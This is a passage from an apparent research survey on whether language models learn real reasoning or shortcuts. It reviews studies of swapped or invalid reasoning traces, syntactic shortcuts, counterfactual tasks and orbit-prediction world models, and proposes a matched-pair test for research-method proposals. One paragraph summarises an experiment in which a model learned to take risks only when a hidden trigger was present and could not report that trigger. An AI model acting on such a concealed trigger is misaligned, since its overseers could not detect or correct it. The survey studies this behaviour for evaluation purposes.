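RL did not reliably make the traces more valid. Valmeekam and colleagues applied GRPO with a reward that depended only on whether the path was correct, so it did not favour valid traces. For the model trained on random walls and correct traces, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct answers with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the model trained on loop-free mazes, both figures rose.

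### The same experiment on pretrained models and other tasks

Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the swap with Qwen3-8B-Base, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, using logs written as English sentences. The model did worse on all five types of maze when trained on swapped traces than when trained on correct ones. On four types, it also did worse with swapped traces than with no traces, and on the fifth it solved under 1% of mazes either way. These results seem to differ from those of the small models, although the paper describes them as largely consistent.

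In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tried the swap on synthetic school mathematics. Their models had 124 million parameters and also started from random weights. Each problem describes quantities that depend on each other, such as the number of manatees in a salt marsh and the number of organs in a manatee. A program can check which quantities each step should use. The training problems needed up to 15 operations.

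In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 4,618 long traces for competition mathematics. In one version, they replaced all the reasoning steps with steps from other problems but kept the worked solution at the end. The table compares these experiments, with all scores as percentages of problems solved.

| Model and test | No traces | Correct traces | Traces from other problems |
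|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze model, familiar mazes | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Small maze model, mazes with longer corridors | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, familiar mazes | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, mazes with longer corridors | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |
| Small mathematics model, up to 15 operations | 87.6 | 100.0 | 81.7 |
| Small mathematics model, 20 operations | 18.0 | 83.3 | 16.5 |
| 32-billion-parameter model, competition mathematics | 49.5 | 66.3 | 44.5 |

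Only the small maze models gained from unrelated traces. In the other rows, unrelated traces were slightly worse than no traces, and correct traces helped most on problems unlike the training problems. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 56.7% before any fine-tuning, so training on unrelated steps made it worse. The finding that a trace's content hardly matters therefore seems limited to one task and one kind of model. Starting from random weights can't fully explain why the maze models differed, because the small mathematics model also started from random weights.

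On the cave-like mazes, however, Qwen3-8B did best without traces, solving 61.5%, compared with 53.4% with correct traces and 38.1% with swapped ones.

Li and colleagues also made smaller changes to the traces. Replacing half of the digits with random ones lowered the average score only from 66.3% to 64.2%, and removing words such as "wait" lowered it to 63.0%. Shuffling all the steps lowered it to 56.1%, about the level of the model before fine-tuning. They conclude that structure matters and content does not. However, randomising every digit lowered the score to 2.7%, and using steps from other problems lowered it more than shuffling the problem's own steps. Both results suggest that some of the content matters too. The model can tolerate many local errors, perhaps because it could already do basic arithmetic before fine-tuning.

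#### Traces that only look wrong

An unreadable trace can also be useful. Puduppully and colleagues shuffled the words and numbers in the first part of each trace. When they shuffled about a fifth of the tokens, the model solved 60.1% of problems with 23 operations, compared with 58.0% for a model trained on clean traces. No trace passed the checker, but the shuffled part still contained the intermediate values, so the model may have carried out much the same calculation. Shuffling more of the trace reduced accuracy.

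The model trained on clean traces also reached some right answers through invalid traces. The trace was invalid in 0.5% of its right answers at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. Just over half of the invalid traces at 23 operations had correct form and arithmetic, and failed only when the program compared them with the problem, usually because a step used the wrong quantity.

Luck explains some of these right answers. The arithmetic has only 23 possible results, and a program that always answered zero would be right about 15% of the time. But Puduppully and colleagues' counts imply that at least 30% of the invalid traces at 23 operations led to the right answer. Sometimes two quantities have the same value, so a step can use the wrong one without changing the result. Similarly, a model can recommend pseudo-labelling for the wrong reason and still be right if the lab has plenty of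 unlabelled images.

### Traces that reach the wrong answer

*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) used more natural errors. The researchers had a 27-billion-parameter model attempt mathematics problems many times, then separated the traces with right final answers from those with wrong ones. They trained smaller models on each set, and on solutions written by people.

With 594 school mathematics problems, the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B reached 29% after training on human solutions, 38% on right-answer traces and 40% on wrong-answer traces. On the harder MATH500, the figures were 17%, 23% and 19%. All of these are the best test scores from any point in training, so they are somewhat optimistic. The 2-point difference between human solutions and wrong-answer traces on MATH500's 500 problems could be due to chance, but the 11-point difference on school mathematics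 is too large for that.

In Countdown, the arithmetic game from Ren and colleagues' experiments, Gemma-2-2B solved only 16% of the puzzles after training on wrong-answer traces, compared with 36% after training on right-answer traces. One wrong operation usually ruins a Countdown solution, so a nearly correct trace may be less instructive there.

Chandra and colleagues give two reasons why wrong answers can be good training material. The first is that models learn more easily from a related model's text than from text written by people. When the 27-billion-parameter model paraphrased the human solutions, Gemma-2-2B improved from 17% to 20% on MATH500, and the 9-billion-parameter version improved from 30% to 37%. The paraphrasing was meant to leave the mathematics unchanged, so the wording evidently matters.

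The second reason is that a trace can go wrong at the end and still contain good steps. In a sample of ten wrong-answer traces, six had only minor problems. In a sample of ten right-answer traces, four were fundamentally flawed. One flawed trace concerns a student who must choose four of six courses, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses. It counts the same three programmes three times and gets nine, which happens to be the right answer.

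To see how much error a model can tolerate, Chandra and colleagues mixed traces that reached the right answer with nonsensical ones that used invented formulas and false lemmas. Gemma-2-2B scored 12% before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it scored 23% with no nonsense in the data, and 18%, 14%, 12% and 8% as the share of nonsense rose to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. Fine-tuning on fluent nonsense alone therefore made the model worse at mathematics, which would be surprising if only the style of a trace mattered.

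Selecting traces by their final answer therefore keeps some bad reasoning and discards some good reasoning. Gu and colleagues' reconstructed traces would all pass such a filter, regardless of the reasoning they contain.

### Trace length and difficulty

A model might copy the look of a teacher's reasoning without learning when a problem needs more of it. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, tested this with DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model trained with RL, and six smaller models trained on its traces with SFT. For problems in arithmetic, logic and everyday causal judgement, they compared the length of each model's trace with the time people took to solve the problem.

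The correlation between the logarithms of length and time, which measures how closely a model's effort matches what people find hard, was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1. It averaged 0.53 for the instruction-following models that Hu and colleagues used as the students' starting points, and 0.34 for the six students. The students' average accuracy nevertheless rose from 85.7% to 90.0%.

Hu and colleagues propose a "Linear Inflation Law" to explain the drop from 0.53 to 0.34, but the law cannot account for it. Under the law, the students multiply the length of their old answers by about 2.44. This adds the same constant to the logarithm of every length, which leaves the correlation unchanged. The law came from a regression on average tokens per correct answer, which gives little information about individual problems.

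Hu and colleagues also conclude that human-like effort emerges from RL and not from imitation. Their comparison cannot establish this, because the teacher is much larger than the students and no student was trained with RL instead of SFT. DeepSeek-V3, a large model that was not trained to write long reasoning traces, already had a correlation of 0.56. They blame the copying of traces rather than SFT in general.

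The maze experiments also compared the length of the model's trace with the length of the A\* search. The rank correlation was 0.98 on familiar mazes but only 0.02 on grids with randomly placed walls. The model had learned how long a search should be for only one kind of maze.

### When fine-tuning removes the traces

Most collections of scientific questions and answers contain no reasoning traces. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four reasoning models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on chemistry answers that included explanations but no separate trace. Two of the models, including Qwen3-8B, stopped writing traces for chemistry questions altogether, but their accuracy on those questions rose to between 50% and 57%.

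The effect spread to school mathematics. After training in its default format, Qwen3-8B wrote a complete trace for only 60% of the problems, and its overall accuracy was 80%. It was right on 98% of the problems with a complete trace, which implies about 53% on the rest. This suggests that the model could still reason but often didn't. It doesn't prove that the missing traces caused the errors, because the problems with traces may have been easier.

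Small details in the data format had large effects. When the chemistry examples omitted the trace entirely, a Llama model stopped writing traces for chemistry. When the examples contained an empty space for the trace, the same model still wrote complete traces for 71% of the questions. Most of the models also kept many of their traces when the empty space was left out of the loss, so that training no longer rewarded them for writing nothing there.

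### Rules learned from examples without reasoning

A model can also learn a rule from training data that contains no reasoning. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on scattered observations that together revealed a hidden fact. In one task, the models learned to predict the distance and direction between well-known cities and places with names such as "City 50337". Each of five such places had 5,045 training examples. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so no single example came close to revealing a place's location.

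Treutlein and colleagues then asked what City 50337 was, without showing the models any distances or letting them write a trace. GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time. When asked to choose a typical food of the place from a list that included foods of neighbouring countries, it gave the right one an average probability of 57%. No training example mentioned a food or the real name of a hidden city.

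In another task, the models saw the outputs of 19 simple functions, each with a meaningless name. One function divided by 3 and rounded down, so it gave 6 for the input 19. GPT-3.5 could often define a function in code, and could also work backwards from an output to an input. It did well even with unusual functions such as x + 883, but struggled with those that combined multiplication and addition.

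A third task used biased coins. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time, but the training data gave only one flip at a time. In 22 of 24 fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5, the probabilities the model assigned to the two biases revealed which coin it had seen, although few of its direct answers were correct.

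These models learned by SFT on bare answers, so they had only numbers and coin flips to imitate. In learning to predict those outputs, they picked up information they could use to answer quite different questions, which is hard to describe as surface imitation. However, the abilities were unreliable, and the models performed poorly on the hardest task, which mixed two unnamed functions together.

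#### What the models had learned

Later work suggests the models reasoned less than these results might imply. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), Wang, Engels and colleagues repeated the city and function tasks with Gemma 3 12B and found that fine-tuning often amounted to adding one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. Training such a vector directly and adding it wherever the hidden name appeared worked as well as ordinary fine-tuning or better.

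They suggest that the base model already represents cities and simple functions, and that training, rather than creating a new concept, finds a vector that makes the new name behave like an existing one. The model would then answer questions about food using what it already knew about the city.

The outcome also depended on which weights the researchers trained. The model hardly ever identified the hidden city or function when they trained added weights in every layer, but when they trained them in one well-chosen layer, it identified the function reliably and the city some of the time. The loss and the examples were the same in both cases, so these alone did not determine how the model generalised.

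Wang and colleagues also repeated two experiments by Betley and colleagues (2025) on how narrow training can spread to other behaviour. In the first, a model learned to pick the riskier of two options, though neither was labelled as risky, and could afterwards describe itself as risk-taking. In the second, the model learned to take risks only when a trigger was present. It followed this rule almost perfectly in new examples of the same kind, but did worse than the untrained model on questions about the trigger. A model's failure to state a rule is therefore weak evidence that it isn't following one.

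The same ability can produce false conclusions. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that generalising from new facts and inventing false ones come from a single mechanism, which associates concepts even where there is no causal link. A model that connects "scarce labels" with "pseudo-labelling" might apply that link in new situations as readily as a true one.

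### From mazes and functions to scientific papers

The maze models wrote orderly search logs that were unrelated to the maze, and GPT-3.5 identified a city without writing any reasoning. The presence or absence of a fluent trace is therefore poor evidence of whether a model has learned the logic of its answers. For the hospital with 60 unlabelled scans, a long argument for pseudo-labelling should count for little. The lack of an argument should also count for little if the model keeps choosing suitable methods when the facts change.

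The reasons in scientific traces may still matter despite the maze results, because the pretrained models relied more on relevant content than the small maze models did, and models that propose research methods also start from pretrained ones. In science, too, right answers can probably follow bad reasoning, more often as problems move away from the training data. This pattern appeared in mazes, in synthetic mathematics and in traces by a 27-billion-parameter model. It would be harder to notice in science, because no program can check whether each step uses the right facts.

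The hidden-rule experiments are encouraging for SFT on papers, but they used much better data than papers provide. The function task had about 13 examples for each combination of function and input, and the inputs varied enough to rule out most other rules. A published paper is a single observation with hundreds of details, and in the 100 papers on scarce labels the decisive detail never varies.

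None of the studies of method proposals described earlier trained a model on deliberately corrupted traces. A useful experiment would train three copies of a model on the same contexts and methods but with different traces. The first copy would get the original traces, the second would get traces from other papers, and the third would get traces on the right topic with the decisive reason changed. For example, the altered trace for a paper with abundant images would give a shortage of images as the reason for pseudo-labelling. If the first and third copies responded the same way to the hospital's 60 scans, the reasons in the training traces would have had little effect on the choice of method.

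## Tests in which a shortcut and the underlying rule give different answers

Training models on altered traces is expensive, but a behavioural test uses a model as it is and changes only the question. The tester works out what answers the shortcut and the rule would each lead a model to give, then looks for questions on which they differ.

Suppose, for the hospital with 60 unlabelled scans, a model following the shortcut would propose pseudo-labelling 95% of the time and a model following the rule would do so 10% of the time. The model following the rule is then 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 times as likely to propose something else. But a model that never proposes pseudo-labelling would also pass the hospital test, so a tester needs several kinds of cases.

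### Sentence patterns as a shortcut

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use a question's grammatical pattern in place of its meaning. In their best-known example, a model correctly answered "France" to "Where is Paris located?". It also answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech but makes no sense.

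To control what the models learned, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 synthetic examples. The facts came from Wikipedia and covered 17 relations, such as that between a place and its country or a work and its genre. Each relation had its own deliberately neutral sentence pattern, such as "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y."

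The models then had to complete five kinds of sentences. One kept the exact training wording, three replaced words with synonyms, antonyms or random words of the same part of speech, and one paraphrased the sentence in a new pattern. Each kind also had a version that borrowed the pattern of an unrelated relation, such as the genre pattern for a place and its country. The table gives the percentage of correct completions with the relation's own pattern, then with a borrowed one.

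| Wording | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 93 / 42 | 92 / 51 | 94 / 40 |
| Synonyms | 91 / 40 | 91 / 43 | 93 / 42 |
| Antonyms | 90 / 41 | 90 / 49 | 93 / 56 |
| Random words | 24 / 25 | 22 / 27 | 13 / 24 |
| Paraphrase | 53 / 44 | 75 / 63 | 84 / 50 |

The results suggest that these models relied on the pattern. They did not do well with every pattern, as they would have if they had simply memorised that Paris goes with France. They also did no worse with antonyms than with synonyms, whereas a model that used the meaning of the sentence would have. But the pattern was not enough, because the models were right at most 24% of the time when random words filled it. The answer "France" to the nonsensical sentence is therefore not typical of these experiments.

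The training data also made the pattern useful. A person can have a "fundamental association" with a birthplace, a religion or an award, and only the pattern indicates which one such a neutral sentence is about. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can teach this shortcut when the data favour it, and that even the largest model learned it. Papers on scarce labels may contain similar stock phrases, and a model could choose pseudo-labelling because of them.

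Shaib and colleagues also looked for the shortcut in existing models. When they replaced words with synonyms in a tweet sentiment task, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% with familiar patterns and 48% with unfamiliar ones, and GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%. However, they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its exact wording. A pattern that made the model fail once will often make it fail again after a few words change, so some of the gap comes from this definition. They call the GPT-4o result speculative because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the model was trained on this data. They did not test reasoning models.

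### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Another kind of test changes the rules of a familiar task so that the habitual answer is wrong. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave models familiar tasks with unfamiliar assumptions, such as addition in base 9. In base 9, 14 + 17 is 32, but a model that recites ordinary base-10 arithmetic will answer 31. Models did much worse on such tasks than on the usual versions.

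*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 models on variants of 100 questions from GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems that models may have seen in training. The researchers wrote 50 variants of each question with different names and numbers. The models did worse on the variants, which the researchers took as a sign that the models could not really reason.

That conclusion has not held up well. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the test on 20 of the models, treating variants of the same question as related rather than independent. Only 8 models showed a statistically significant change in accuracy, and for 5 of them the change was no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, so some of the remaining errors may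 be arithmetic mistakes. A non-significant result with 100 questions does not rule out a small drop, but it is too weak to support a general conclusion about reasoning.

GSM-Symbolic is also a limited test of whether a model can identify when a method applies, because changing names and numbers leaves the solution plan the same. A model that had learned to match plans to kinds of story would pass. This may be why fine-tuning helps so much. In *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026), ordinary SFT on worked solutions raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on the variants from 52.9% to 70.7%, and a form of training that concentrates on the logical relations in a problem raised it to 79.6%. SFT taught more than the wording of particular questions, but the result doesn't show that the model could identify when a plan would fail.

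Mirzadeh and colleagues also inserted irrelevant clauses into some questions, which lowered accuracy by up to 65%. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, studied such failures in the 2024 model Llama-3.3-70B. As a control, they inserted neutral descriptions that had the same length and numbers as the distracting clauses but were less likely to mislead. Without this control, a drop in accuracy might come from the longer question rather than the distraction. They also compared questions that need one extra step with questions padded to the same length that do not.

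#### Results for newer models

RL does not necessarily stop models from reciting. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested RL-trained models on problems whose premises contradict known facts. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.2% on these problems and 74.8% on the comparison set, while a 3-billion-parameter model scored 36.0% and 64.2%. In their traces, the models often fell back on the familiar fact instead of using the new premise.

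Sometimes the altered task is harder. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) used two kinds of questions about computer programs. In an intervention, the model is given a changed input and must work out the new output. In a counterfactual, it is given an output that has already occurred and must work out what that output would have been with a different input. To do this, it may first have to infer values it cannot see. The reasoning models QwQ-32B and o4-mini were almost perfect on interventions in code but got fewer than half of the counterfactuals right. A model could fail to infer the hidden values even if it was not reciting anything.

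In *The Illusion of What If* (2026), six leading models explained at length what would follow from an altered premise. GPT-5.5 came first and Claude Opus 4.7 second, but all six were far from perfect. They did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where stable mechanisms determine more of the consequences. Stronger models have come out since. An incomplete answer to such an open question may also reflect the difficulty of following many consequences at once rather than a preference for familiar facts.

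There is also evidence that models can follow a rule when common patterns in text favor a different answer. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages with unusual rules to five models, including GPT-4o and a base Llama model, and gave no examples of the expected output. For most of the rules, most models' output shifted in the direction the instructions required, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. The paper presents this as proof that such rule-following exists, not as a measure of how reliable it is.

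Models recite on some tasks and do more than recite on others, so a test of research methods has to measure recitation on tasks that use those methods.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that predicts well has learned a law it could apply to other problems. In their example from astronomy, Kepler could predict the paths of planets from their geometry, but Newton's laws explained the paths and could also be used to work out other things, such as forces.

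Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded positions at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network that underlies most language models, to predict the next position. The model had 109 million parameters, and they trained it on 20 billion tokens, each standing for a narrow range of values of one coordinate.

The model predicted positions in new solar systems very accurately. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position. At 100 steps ahead, it was about 1,000 times smaller.

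#### The inductive bias probe

Many rules can fit a small amount of data, and a model's inductive bias is its tendency to learn some of them rather than others. Vafa and colleagues test this tendency by fine-tuning copies of a model on small, artificial datasets in which the output depends only on the true state of the system. If the model already organises its inputs by that state, it should extend the new task to other inputs according to their state too.

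They explain the idea with a token that moves along a line of five positions. The model sees only a list of moves. Starting from the first position, "right, right" and "right, right, left, right" both end at the third, so they lead to the same state. The researchers randomly assign each position a 0 or a 1, fine-tune the model on 100 examples, and look at its predictions for other lists of moves. They repeat this with 100 datasets and compute two scores:

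Respecting state = P(m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′))

Distinguishing state = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

Here x and x′ are two inputs, φ(x) is the state that x leads to, and m is the fine-tuned model. A model that gives the same answer to every input respects state perfectly but never distinguishes states, so both scores are needed. Vafa and colleagues rescale them so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

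On the five-position line, the transformer scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads its input one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92. But all the models had learned to make only legal moves.

For the board game Othello, where the state is the position of the pieces, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, although 99.9% of its top predictions were legal moves. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the models group together boards that allow the same moves. When they fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one, which is all that predicting legal moves requires.

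The scores only partly reflect how useful a model's training was. Before it learned Othello, the transformer scored 0.71 for respecting state and 0.84 for distinguishing it, and training did not improve either score. But training greatly improved the model's ability to learn new facts about the board. Its accuracy at saying which player had more pieces was 95.6% with this training and 75.4% without it. Vafa and colleagues find that models with better probe scores tend to transfer better, but a low score does not mean that a model has learned nothing about the state.

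#### Forces and false laws

The state of a solar system varies continuously, so two inputs rarely share exactly the same state. For orbits, Vafa and colleagues therefore replaced the two scores with a comparison against an "oracle" that received the true state. They fine-tuned 100 copies of the model on different functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, then measured how similar the copies' predictions were for the two inputs in each pair. The model often made similar predictions for very different states, and different predictions for very similar ones.

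They also fine-tuned the model to predict gravitational force, which follows directly from the state:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, and r is the distance between them. After training on 1% of the forces in our own solar system, the model predicted the others poorly. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five samples of the model's predictions, which they call galaxies:

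| Sample | Formula for the predicted force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1 / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the formulas do not include distance. The researchers gave the true state to a simple method that copies the forces from the two most similar known cases. Symbolic regression on this method's predictions found Newton's law in all five samples, so it could find the law when the predictions followed it.

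Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but the evidence supports a weaker claim. All five samples were drawn at random from one fine-tuned model's predictions on the same test systems, so there were no separate galaxies for the model to apply separate laws to. More likely, its predictions followed no short formula, and the search program found a different formula that happened to fit each sample. The main result, that the predictions do not follow Newton's law, still holds.

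Vafa and colleagues tried a similar task on three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave the models the positions of a planet and ten values of the force on it, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other positions were poor. The training data of all three surely included Newton's law many times, so the models probably failed to recognise that it applied.

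### Replies to the orbit study

Two groups have disputed what the orbit study shows about transformers. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute its result to the training set-up. When each coordinate is turned into one of 7,000 tokens, the model has to learn from data which values are close together. Liu and colleagues therefore trained transformers on the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the past positions, which stopped small errors from building up.

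They then varied how many past positions the model could see. With 100, its internal activity predicted the shape of the orbit almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the force less accurately (about 0.9). With only two, it predicted the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the shape less accurately (about 0.9).

A simple approximation explains why two positions favour the force:

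position(t + Δt) ≈ 2 × position(t) − position(t − Δt) + acceleration(t) × Δt²

A model given only two positions cannot fit an ellipse to a long path, so it has to compute the acceleration, which depends on the force. But the models given more positions predicted orbits better, so training only for accurate prediction does not favor Newton's approach over Kepler's. Liu and colleagues got a model to compute the force by withholding the positions it needed to fit an ellipse, and they knew what to withhold because they already knew the law.

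Liu and colleagues gave all their simulated stars the same mass. If the mass varied, two positions would not be enough to predict the third, because a heavier star accelerates a planet more. This set-up recovered how the force depends on distance, but not on mass. They also did not repeat the fine-tuning test, so it is unknown whether their model would use the force when learning a new task.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object to the test itself. They replicated the orbit model and found that a linear formula could estimate the force from its internal activity. In unfamiliar systems, the estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values, but after the model was fine-tuned on forces, the correlation was 0.05. They argue that fine-tuning had erased what the test was meant to measure. Every star in their copy of the fine-tuning data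 had the same mass, so training put little pressure on the model to keep knowledge that mattered only in other systems.

This is a serious objection to the test on our solar system, which has only one star. It applies less well to the false laws, because Vafa and colleagues trained the model on thousands of systems with varying star masses before they looked for formulas. Internò and colleagues' formula is also only approximate. It contains a 1/r² term, but adds another term for distance and mass instead of multiplying by the masses.

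The two sides are partly answering different questions, because a model can contain information about the force without using it when it learns a new task. A model that proposes methods has to use the information it contains, since knowing that pseudo-labelling needs plenty of images doesn't help if the model ignores it.

Other researchers have recovered parts of the physics. Vafa and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which a network recovered Newton's law of gravity, but its design already included Newton's laws of motion. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes a model trained on simulated positions and velocities whose internal frequencies followed Kepler's relation between the size of an orbit and its period, with a fitted exponent of −1.4991 (the correct value is −1.5). Kepler's relation is a regularity of the orbits, which Newton's law explains.

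Systems trained with rewards can also succeed without understanding. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied systems that learn to control simulated objects, such as a pole balanced on a cart. Two of the systems earned high rewards although their internal predictions of what would happen next were poor. The researchers removed the parts of one of these systems that were trained to predict rewards and choose actions, and planned with its internal predictions alone. When that system had learned from images, its performance on the pole and on a pendulum dropped sharply. Its high reward was therefore not evidence that it had an accurate model of the physics.

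### A matched-pair test for research methods

Vafa and colleagues' two scores suggest a test for models that propose research methods. The relevant state is the set of facts that determine whether a method works. A model's proposal should change if an edit to the context changes those facts, and stay the same if it doesn't.

Matched pairs of questions can show whether a model is using a shortcut or the underlying rule. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) describes a question as a pair (T, Z), where T is the element that the tester changes and Z is everything else. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) applies the same idea to grammar, using sentences with identical structures that describe either plausible events, such as doctors prescribing, or implausible ones, such as doctors delivering mail. In a test of research methods, T would be the fact that the usual method depends on, and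 Z would be the research problem.

For scarce labels, the test could use four versions of one context:

1. **Original.** The hospital has 40 labelled scans and 20,000 unlabelled ones. Its library has 20,000 books.
2. **Reason changed.** The hospital has only 60 unlabelled scans.
3. **Control.** The hospital has 20,000 unlabelled scans again, but its library has 60 books.
4. **Copies.** The hospital has 20,000 unlabelled files, but they are copies of the same 60 scans.

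The second version differs from the first in one number. The control changes an equally large number by the same amount, so a model that only reacts to edits or to small numbers will change its answer on the control too. The fourth version keeps the large number but removes the reason for using pseudo-labelling.

The tester should check that the edit makes a different method the best one. One way is to take a large set of labelled scans, hide all but 40 of the labels, and try several methods with 20,000 and then with 60 of the remaining scans. If the same method is best both times, the pair doesn't belong in the test. This check also shows which method is best without relying on what the original authors chose.

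#### Keeping out leaked papers

The contexts should come from papers that became public after the training data cutoffs for both the base model and the fine-tuning. Each paper should be dated by its first public draft, since a conference may publish it months after the draft appears online. The model should also not have web search.

In an ordinary test, a model looks better than it is if it saw the paper in training. Gu and colleagues' model, for example, probably recalled the method named LEPA from a paper in its training data. In a matched pair, having seen the paper can make a model look worse, because it may repeat the paper's method even after the edit and so appear to follow the correlation more than it does on unfamiliar problems. Running the same test on older papers would show how large this effect is.

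The training data of later models can include both the new papers and any published test based on them. The testers could keep some of the pairs private and write more as new papers appear.

#### A worked scoring table

Each model would produce, say, 50 rollouts for each version. People who do not know which version a proposal came from would record whether pseudo-labelling is its main method. A simple score is

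(original − changed) − |original − control|

where each term is the percentage of rollouts that propose pseudo-labelling. The first part rewards a model for dropping the method when the reason for it disappears, and the second subtracts any change caused by an irrelevant edit. The same formula works for the copies, with their percentage in place of "changed".

**All the numbers in this table are invented.**

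| Imaginary model | Original | Reason changed | Control | Copies | Score, reason changed | Score, copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows "labels are scarce" | 96 | 94 | 96 | 94 | 2 | 2 |
| Reacts to any edit | 90 | 36 | 38 | 40 | 2 | −2 |
| Watches the number of scans | 92 | 8 | 90 | 92 | 82 | −2 |
| Follows the reason | 92 | 8 | 90 | 14 | 82 | 76 |
| Avoids pseudo-labelling | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

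For the model that follows the reason, the first score is (92 − 8) − |92 − 90| = 82. The model that avoids pseudo-labelling gives an acceptable answer in the second version 96% of the time, but its score is close to zero because it gives the same answer when pseudo-labelling would work. The model that relies on the number of scans does as well as the one that follows the reason, except on the copies.

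A full evaluation would also need to grade what the model proposes instead. When unlabelled data is scarce, it is sensible to start from a network trained on related scans, but not to train a large network from scratch on 40 scans.

The test needs many contexts, and more rollouts of the same context cannot replace them, because those rollouts are related, just as Długosz and colleagues treated the variants of a question as related. Suppose the test has 50 contexts from different papers, on different methods, and the scores vary between contexts with a standard deviation of 40 points. The standard error of the average is 40 / √50, or about 5.7 points, which gives a margin of about ±11 points. To compare SFT with RL, the testers would run the same contexts on the base model, the model after SFT, and the model after SFT and RL. If the errors were independent, the difference between two of these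 models would have a margin of about ±16 points. Detecting a difference as small as many of those in the studies of method proposals would require more contexts.

### Shortcuts in the edited cases

A high score would show that the model's proposals depend on the facts the testers varied, in problems like those they chose. Existing tests of method proposals do not provide this direct evidence about behaviour. A high score would not show that the model's trace gives the real basis for its choice, or that the model reasons as a scientist does. It would also provide little evidence of how the model responds to conditions the testers left out, such as unlabelled scans from a different kind of scanner.

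The edited cases could also introduce new shortcuts. Authors seldom report that they have only 60 unlabelled scans unless it matters, so including this detail may hint that the usual method is wrong. A model might learn to make an unusual proposal whenever the context contains an odd detail. If another language model writes the edits, its style could also reveal which cases were edited.

Models can be good at spotting such signs. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 on logic problems written in abstract symbols to keep out familiar content. In over a dozen of the 70 relevant problems, the model recognised that the formulas encoded a graph-colouring problem, in which connected points must have different colours, and reasoned about it as one. Recognising the hidden structure was an achievement, but it meant that the test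 no longer measured reasoning without familiar content in those cases.

In the research test, every version should state the number of unlabelled scans, so that mentioning it is not a hint. In half the pairs, the usual method should fail in the original context and work in the edited one. The testers could also ask people, or train a simple program, to pick out the edited contexts without considering the method. If either the people or the program can do so better than chance, a model might be able to as well. Real papers in which researchers rejected the usual method would be a further check, because nobody altered them for the test.

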